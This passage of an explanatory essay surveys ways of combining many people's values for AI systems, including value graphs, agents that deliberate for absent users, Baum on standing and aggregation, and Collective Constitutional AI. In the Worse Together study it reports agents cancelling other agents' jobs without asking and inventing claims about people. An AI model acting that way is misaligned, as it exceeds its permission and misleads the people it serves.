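Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. For instance, a parent might switch from trying to instil discipline in a child to trying to awaken the child's curiosity. If most people called the change wise and few disagreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the graph.

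This comes closer to the deliberative view than a vote on preferences, because participants judge which changes of mind are improvements. It can also produce a result that neither side proposed. Republicans and Democrats sometimes began with different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than both. Disagreement about direction led the researchers to drop only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes. Afterwards, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side of politics.

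That is a remarkable amount of agreement on topics like abortion, but some of it may come from the method. A language model wrote the stories, and each one presented the change as a discovery, which encourages approval. People who agree about values can also disagree about how they apply to a case. Ana, Ben and Cho might all agree that it is wise to respect a patient's considered wishes but disagree about whether this patient had considered hers. Because people judge each arrow separately, the arrows could in principle form a loop, like a majority cycle. The participants also did not get to use a model trained on the graph, and the Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the values have consequences that some people dislike.

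### Sending an agent to the discussion

The most ambitious approach is to let the models do the talking. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. They recruited 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

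- In direct discussion, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that were playing other people.
- With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. When they compared the three processes on a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a longer questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

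The 68% figure depends on how the researchers measured satisfaction. The effects they report imply that agents closed about 58% of the gap when people compared the processes directly, but only 40% in ratings people gave during the discussions. Still, on every measure, people preferred sending an agent to leaving the decision to one model.

Better representation might not close the rest of the gap. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part. Some complained of losing control, and one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion and were glad to have help.

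Participants' own preferred budgets also changed slightly more when they took part in the discussion themselves, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The deliberative view predicts a difference in this direction. However, each participant was the only human in the group, so the study can't show what happens when several people disagree. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried, participants split evenly.

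### Who wins when agents argue

Anthis and colleagues looked for sources of unfair influence in 5,947 further discussions, with AI-generated characters in place of the people. They measured a character's influence by the overlap between its preferred budget and the group's. If Ana wants to split 100 points 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities, and the group gives each priority 25, the two budgets have 80 points in common and the overlap is 80%.

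Characters got closer to what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference, which counts against the hope that better arguments would sway the agents.

Once people learn this, they have a reason to make their agents stubborn and long-winded. In the human study, participants with less cooperative agents were also keener than average on being represented rather than taking part. Limits on message length and a random speaking order could remove some of these advantages. But a length limit that stops Ben from padding his case could also prevent Cho from explaining a complicated one.

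### Do agents change their minds as people do?

If agents are to deliberate for people, they should reach roughly the outcome the people would have reached. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human discussions with AI versions of the same groups. Among groups in which everyone spoke, 51% of human groups ended in complete agreement, compared with 85% of groups of ordinary chat models and 96% of groups of reasoning models.

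Agents may agree this easily on policy too. Before turning to budgets, Anthis and colleagues had agents write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

The task in the consensus study had a right answer, but a simulation of a real public debate gives similar cause for doubt. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from participants' survey records and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debate didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real participants than having each one reason alone.

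A good discussion process isn't enough either. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) examined 1,980 discussions among AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents matched humans on the quality of the process, but their reasoning as a group improved only slightly. The gains were mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones, which a group relies on its ethics to settle.

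Some of these problems also appear on a live platform. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where agents join discussions for absent users, write statements, and rank one another's statements. The agents' opinions were more alike when they wrote from stored notes about their users than when they had interviewed the users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

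Users can correct anything their agents write, but only eight of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that most weren't checking. Low and colleagues note that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part, and that their platform leaves most of the deliberation to the agents. Ana's agent may adjust its position in response to a good argument from Ben's, but Ana won't learn anything from it unless she reads about it.

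### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Separate agents can also fail at simpler tasks than moral argument. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In 77 scenarios, users had to share something limited, such as computing power or a clinic's appointments. With Claude Opus 5, the results on three of the tasks were:

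| Task | One agent per user | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 81% | 92% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic (success rate) | 71% | 84% |

On the fourth task, which involved group bookings and food orders, the shared agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

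The teams failed in familiar ways. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models repeatedly cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without asking. In the group bookings, agents often completed an order before seeing a message about what someone needed. More than half of the Claude teams' attempts included an invented claim about a person.

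The clinic is the closest of these tasks to the hospital committee. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to help these patients, at least one agent had learned all the relevant facts. Like a committee that accepts both conditions but not the conclusion, the team had what it needed and didn't act on it. More conversation didn't solve the problem. Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message each other, but could still read shared notes about the patients, did better than teams whose agents could, by 81% to 70% in the runs that allowed a comparison.

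Clear procedures helped much more. Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to find urgent patients a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams rose to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent. For group bookings, blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of previously failed attempts succeed.

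These results don't show that a single shared agent would represent a group's ethics better. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a good outcome, such as finishing the most valuable jobs. Ana, Ben and Cho have no agreed way to judge outcomes, so a shared agent would have to choose one for them, probably without saying so.

Virtual democracy avoids most of these coordination failures because its models only vote, and a fixed rule combines their votes. No model can miss a message or cancel another's vote. But this also means that Ben's model cannot pass information to Cho's about what the patient said before her sedation.

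## Whose values should the combined model carry?

Ana, Ben and Cho each have a model on the hospital committee, but the patients who need the drug do not. Whoever set up the system made that choice before any model was trained. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers always have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

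A designer can't leave these choices to the system, because someone has to specify whom to consult before the system can consult anyone. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum argues that developers who have a system learn ethics from society still make ethical decisions when they choose whom to include and what to ask, although some may like this approach because it seems to spare them such decisions.

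### Who has standing?

Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its riders. Driving faster suits them, but everyone else gets the extra pollution, so even a perfect model of the riders would leave out most of the people it affects. Baum cites a study in which the way a self-driving car was programmed changed its energy efficiency by 13%.

The food-donation study left out the people who would eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that pantries don't usually tell clients where the food comes from, so clients knew little about how the charity worked. For privacy reasons, the charity also had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on pantry and shelter staff to speak for the clients.

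These were real obstacles, but the researchers had interviewed clients for an earlier study, and they took the models' factors from it. So clients may have influenced which factors the models considered, but they had no vote on how much each factor counted. Staff who serve hungry people probably understand many of their needs, though they may also care about things that clients don't, such as convenient delivery times. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

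Whether to include children is a similar problem. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and young people tend to disagree with their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Baum thinks that leaving children out may do limited harm if their parents have standing, because parents care a great deal about their children's future.

People who don't exist yet have weaker protection. Suppose the committee also controls a last-resort antibiotic, and each use slightly raises the chance that bacteria will become resistant. Most of the harm will fall on future patients, whom nobody can consult. The committee could appoint someone to speak for them, but would then have to decide how many votes that person gets. A representative with one vote per future patient would always win, while one with a single vote in a committee of four could easily lose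 every time.

Because the result depends on who has standing, people have a reason to manipulate who has it. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how people might try to bias a system by changing the society it learns from, even through fertility policy or genocide. On a hospital committee, someone could bias the combined model just by appointing two like-minded colleagues the week before the members' models are trained.

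### Measuring a view can change it

Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that learns from her views on how people ought to drive will save energy. One could argue that either car represents her true values. The food charity's employee was in a similar position, because she gave travel time more weight in comparisons than in her written rule, but she got to choose between her two models.

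Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. Their estimates of the yearly discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, and partly because they used different methods.

For the antibiotic, a discount rate of 5% a year would make one life saved today worth about 11 lives saved in 50 years. At −6%, one life saved in 50 years would be worth about 22 saved today. At an infinite rate, future lives would count for nothing. A developer who picks a method because its answer seems most sensible is using their own view of what is sensible.

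### Should the system filter out prejudice?

Suppose Ben's past decisions show that he gives less priority to patients from a particular ethnic group. An accurate model of Ben would do the same.

One response is to exclude people with unacceptable views. Baum points out that somebody then has to define who is unfit, and that ideas about mental illness have changed dramatically over time. Excluding Ben would also discard his judgments on everything else.

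Another way to keep out a prejudice like Ben's is to hide the information it depends on. Lee and colleagues left addresses and types of organisation out of their questions for this reason. This works less well if the model learns from real decisions, because Ben saw the patients and knew which group they belonged to. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of patients in the group Ben disfavours live far from the hospital, compared with 20% in the other. If Ben takes one point off for being in the disfavoured group, a model given only distance will learn to take off about 0.6 points for living far away. The prejudice remains in a weaker form, and it now also harms patients in the other group who live far away.

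The committee could instead restrict the decisions, for example by forbidding any policy that treats patients differently because of their ethnicity. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation by what philosophers call public reason, so that principles everyone accepts can justify what the algorithm does. They leave open how to draw the boundary. Any restriction reflects the values of whoever writes it, so the result no longer represents only the members' views. But if the restriction is public, Ben can at least see which of his judgments it overrides and argue about it. He couldn't do that if a language model quietly replaced his opinion with a more respectable one, as digital twins sometimes do.

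Filters also can't supply claims that people never make. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warns that preferences adapt to circumstances. A patient who has always waited longest may have come to see a long wait as normal, and a model tuned to that patient would reflect those low expectations.

### Judgments about other people's private lives

Some views seem unfit to count because of what they are about, even if they aren't hateful. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) illustrated the conflict between private choices and unanimous agreement with two people, Prude and Lewd, and the question of who should read a novel. The same conflict can arise over a medical test.

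Suppose a hospital has one kit left for a genetic test, and either Ana or Ben could use it. Ana thinks people shouldn't try to learn their genetic fate. She would prefer that nobody take the test, but she would rather take it herself than let Ben take it, because she thinks he would handle bad news terribly. Ben thinks people ought to know their risks. He would prefer that Ana take the test, because he thinks she is avoiding the truth, but he would rather take it himself than let the kit go to waste.

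| Comparison | Who settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana takes it, or nobody does | Ana, because it is her body | Nobody |
| Ben takes it, or nobody does | Ben, because it is his body | Ben |
| Ana takes it, or Ben does | Both, because they agree | Ana |

The group therefore ranks Ana taking the test above Ben taking it, Ben taking it above nobody taking it, and nobody taking it above Ana taking it, which is a loop. If the system leaves each person free to choose, Ben takes the test, although both would prefer that Ana take it. If the system follows that shared preference, it tells Ana to take a test she doesn't want.

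Even very limited rights are enough to cause the conflict. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a lecture on Sen's paper, gives a version in which each person's right protects only one of two choices. In Ana and Ben's case, Ana needs only a right to refuse the test and Ben only a right to take it.

The agreement between Ana and Ben is a poor reason to override her, because it depends on what each thinks of the other's private life. One solution, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is to respect unanimity when the group chooses its general rules about rights, and afterwards only in choices those rules permit. A combined model could do this by never putting private questions to a vote. Somebody would still have to decide which questions are private, and the members may disagree. Ben might think vaccination is his own business, while Cho thinks it concerns every patient on the ward.

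### Equal votes, expert votes or votes by stake

Even after the group has settled who votes and on what, it may not want to count everyone equally. When a question has a right answer, there is a good argument for giving experts more weight. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that if voters choose between two options and make independent mistakes, the most accurate method gives each voter the weight

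*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. (This assumes that both options are equally likely to be correct and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.) A specialist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a colleague who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The specialist would outvote five such colleagues, but not six.

The formula works for questions such as whether a patient will survive surgery. It doesn't help decide whether the young have a stronger claim to the drug, because nobody can measure how often Ana is right about that. A doctor's expertise therefore justifies giving the doctor's view extra weight on only part of the decision, and a model that predicts the doctor's final choice doesn't separate that part from the rest.

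Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. In the food-donation study, the charity's staff had the most weight because of what they knew. Weighting by stake would instead have given the most weight to the hungry.

But a large stake is also a conflict of interest. If the patients voted on who should get the drug, each might vote for themselves. The hospital could reduce this problem by asking people to judge a general policy before they know whether they will need the drug.

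The choice of weights needs a separate justification. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that different stages of building an AI system may call for different weights, and that these should be set democratically, for example by a deliberative council that takes expert advice. That would be fairer than letting the developer decide, although someone would have to choose the council.

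### What people think, or what they would think

The members' present views may be confused or badly informed, so perhaps the system should not simply adopt them. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, lived up to their own ideals and had developed together for longer. "Coherent" refers to the wishes that would agree with one another under those conditions.

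The proposal is attractive because a better-informed model would leave out factual mistakes. Some kidney interviewees feared that heavy drinking would damage the new organ. If they were wrong about the medical risk, it would be odd to call that mistake part of their ethics.

Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Benatar probably didn't start with that view, and most people would prefer whatever he thought before. Gabriel adds that being informed and rational about means doesn't rule out unethical goals, so a well-informed Ben might still be prejudiced.

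The designer also has to decide how the imagined reflection proceeds. Yudkowsky wanted people to develop their views together, because he thought social contact would encourage niceness. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and favouritism, and that many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. It is also unclear when the process should stop. Ana might vote one way after an hour's reading, another way after a year of argument with Ben, and a third way after a thousand simulated years.

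In a much more modest version, a committee could correct its members' factual mistakes, show them how their judgments would change, and ask whether they accept the changes. Ana herself could then reject her improved model's judgments, which she couldn't do if the reflection happened entirely inside the system.

### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Even if reflection can't be trusted to lead everyone to the truth, Gabriel argues that designers shouldn't aim to find the correct moral theory and build it in. Each leading theory in Western philosophy seems badly wrong in some cases or fails to settle others. Even if someone found the right one, they probably couldn't persuade everybody else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about what is valuable. A powerful system that acted on one theory would then impose it on people who reject it.

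Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them. One is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights may be an example, since some people defend them on religious grounds, others as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they prevent harm.

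General agreement can hide disagreement about details, though. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but large differences in how they were interpreted. Ana, Ben and Cho could all sign a statement that the drug should be allocated fairly and still be deadlocked.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Suppose the members know only that they will be one of three patients. With the drug, the youngest would gain 40 years of life, the sickest 10 and the third patient 20.

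| Policy | Average years gained | Chance of the drug for the worst-placed patient |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 13.3 | 0 |
| Lottery | 7.8 | 1 in 3 |
| Sickest first | 3.3 | 0 |

Someone who wants the best average result will choose the youngest-first policy, while someone who worries most about being the worst-placed patient will choose the lottery. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about this in the 1970s, and the veil of ignorance doesn't resolve it. But the veil does prevent Ben from favouring a policy because he has a young daughter on the ward.

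Gabriel's remaining approach uses social choice theory. He is doubtful about continually adding up people's preferences, because those preferences are often inconsistent and a total ignores how benefits are distributed. He is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on the system's basic principles. A vote can give principles legitimacy, since people have actually endorsed them.

This differs from virtual democracy, which asks for judgments on cases and lets a program work out the rest. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values or uncertain moral views into one judgment, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. Ana's model has to do moral aggregation when it weighs fairness against years of life, and the committee's voting rule does social aggregation.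 Gabriel's argument is mainly about making social aggregation fair, but a fair procedure can still reach a wrong answer.

### An accurate picture of a group's errors

In the early 1960s, a committee of local citizens in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, then a new and scarce treatment. Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in 1962 that the committee members considered things like income, occupation and marital status. Perfect models of those members would have made the same choices faster and probably looked more objective.

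Gabriel accepts that present-day societies may be making serious moral errors too, and says AI should not be tied too closely to current morality. Defenders of aggregation can reply that a group is wiser than one person. But as Baum points out, that claim depends on a standard of wisdom other than the group's own opinion, and people consult the group partly to avoid relying on such a standard.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) shows how faithfully following people's preferences can preserve an injustice. In 2011, San Francisco began using an algorithm to assign children to schools. Families could rank as many schools as they liked, even all 72 elementary schools, and the algorithm satisfied their rankings as efficiently as the number of places allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation got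 worse, and in 2018 the district voted to replace the system.

Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents to find out why. Some families didn't have the many hours it took to research schools. Wealthier white parents got advice from one another and favoured the same few schools, which were often whiter and wealthier than average. Families without a car couldn't realistically choose a distant school, because there were few bus routes. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have been heavily segregated.

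The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the weakest schools. Most eligible children got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools because their families had ranked those schools first. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which families could not express by ranking existing schools.

The parallel is imperfect because parents were saying what they wanted for their own children, while Ana is saying what would be right for everyone. Models that had learned parents' views about a fair school system might have produced better results. The problem of the missing option still applies directly, however. The committee's models can rank three ways to share a scarce drug, but they can't add the option of buying more.

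Robertson and Salehi still think collecting preferences can build trust when participants have roughly equal power, and they cite the food-donation study as an example. For school assignment, they suggest letting families weigh features such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools. They also suggest giving families a say over the algorithm's priorities and supporting public discussion. Simulations can help with that discussion. In 2014 a doctoral student's simulations persuaded San Francisco's officials to reject a change that would have made access to good schools less equal.

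### Resemblance is not authority

A stranger who could predict all of Ana's votes still wouldn't be entitled to take her place on the committee. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin explained why in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A representative can stand for people by resembling them, as a portrait or a random sample does. But a representative who acts for people usually needs their authorisation and has to answer to them afterwards. Pitkin also thought good representatives should serve people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes.

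Tests of individual models measure only how closely each model matches its member's judgments. A model with 95% accuracy has no more right to vote for Ana than one with 70%, unless she has agreed to let it. Accountability is harder to secure than consent, because Ana can't shame a model or vote it out of office. Somebody who runs the system has to answer to her, and she needs to be able to see how her model voted, challenge the result and take her vote back.

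Her consent also has to be specific. Agreeing to answer 50 questions about kidneys for a study is different from agreeing to let the answers decide who gets one. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and says that withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. How easy this is in practice depends on where the system combines the models. If they vote separately, the hospital can delete Ana's. If the system averages weights and has kept hers, it can remove them with

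new average = (*n* × old average − Ana's weight) / (*n* − 1)

If Ana leaves a group of ten whose average weight is 0.5, and her own weight is 1.4, the average for the remaining nine is 0.4. But if the developer trained a single reward model or language model on everyone's answers together, there is no separate part to subtract, and the developer may have to retrain it without her answers.

Members can also stop participating without formally withdrawing. Eight of the 23 participants in the food-donation study left early because their schedules or jobs had changed. They missed the session in which participants compared their two models and picked the one that represented them better. The final algorithm still included a model for each of them, about a third of its 23 models.

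Models would become outdated even if every member stayed, because people change their minds, and departures quickly make the problem worse. If a tenth of the remaining original members leave each year, about 41% of the original committee will have gone after five years. A system that nobody updates would keep counting their votes and ignore their successors. Lee and colleagues considered letting people join or update their models at any time. A hospital could also give each model an expiry date and ask members to judge a few new cases before renewing it. The extra work would take some of the time that virtual democracy is supposed to save, but without it the members' authorisation becomes a formality.

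### How developers ask the public

Large AI developers mostly ask the public for principles or reactions and then decide what to do with the answers, rather than building a model of each person. The best-known early example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project carried out in 2023. Anthropic was already training its models to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. For this experiment, about 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

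The organisers removed hateful, irrelevant or duplicate statements and favoured those with support across the opinion groups that Polis had found. Anthropic then trained a language model on the resulting constitution, which shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and was about as capable. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing to answer.

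Those are good results, but they don't show how well the model represented the participants. Selecting statements by consensus also left out questions on which the groups disagreed, such as whether an AI system should put individual liberty above collective welfare, and a hospital committee needs answers to questions of that kind.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported a larger comparison between public opinion and its existing Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contentious questions. Their judgments mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided what to change, making some changes and declining or postponing others.

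Other work on participation has often had the same limit. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 research papers that called their approach participatory, and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings of a system without giving them power over its main design decisions. Ordinary user feedback can be even less representative. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, on a principle Baum calls "vote early and often", and a few persistent users taught it to be obscene.

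More recent proposals would involve people sooner. Bachmann and colleagues list the points at which the public could have a say, first in whether to build the system at all, then in the choice of training data, the labelling of examples and the goals of training. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could speak for the public on technical matters. They don't test their theoretical framework with real participants. Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a public funder, is paying for a project on combining people's safety preferences for AI systems. That project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent.

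### One model or several?

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to serve everyone with one model, which a group may not need to do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes several alternatives. A model could present the full range of reasonable answers, let each user steer it towards particular values, or give each answer as often as people in a population would. These suit a chatbot that discusses ethics with millions of users, because one user can hear one view without stopping another from hearing a different one.

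Separate models also suit decisions that mainly affect one person. If Ana is unconscious and her doctors have to decide whether she would want an operation, the relevant model is hers. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a tool of this kind, a language model that would learn from a patient's own writing or past choices to predict which treatment the patient would want. The tool would need strong safeguards but no voting rule, and it would keep Ben's opinion of Ana's private life out of her treatment.

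When a group's decisions affect other people, splitting the group may only shift the problem from its members to those people. Suppose the 100 members split between two hospitals. The 55 who prefer a lottery run one, and the 45 who would treat the youngest first run the other. Every member now works under a policy they support. But an elderly patient, who still has no vote at either hospital, has a chance of getting the drug at one and almost none at the other, and an ambulance driver may decide where the patient goes.
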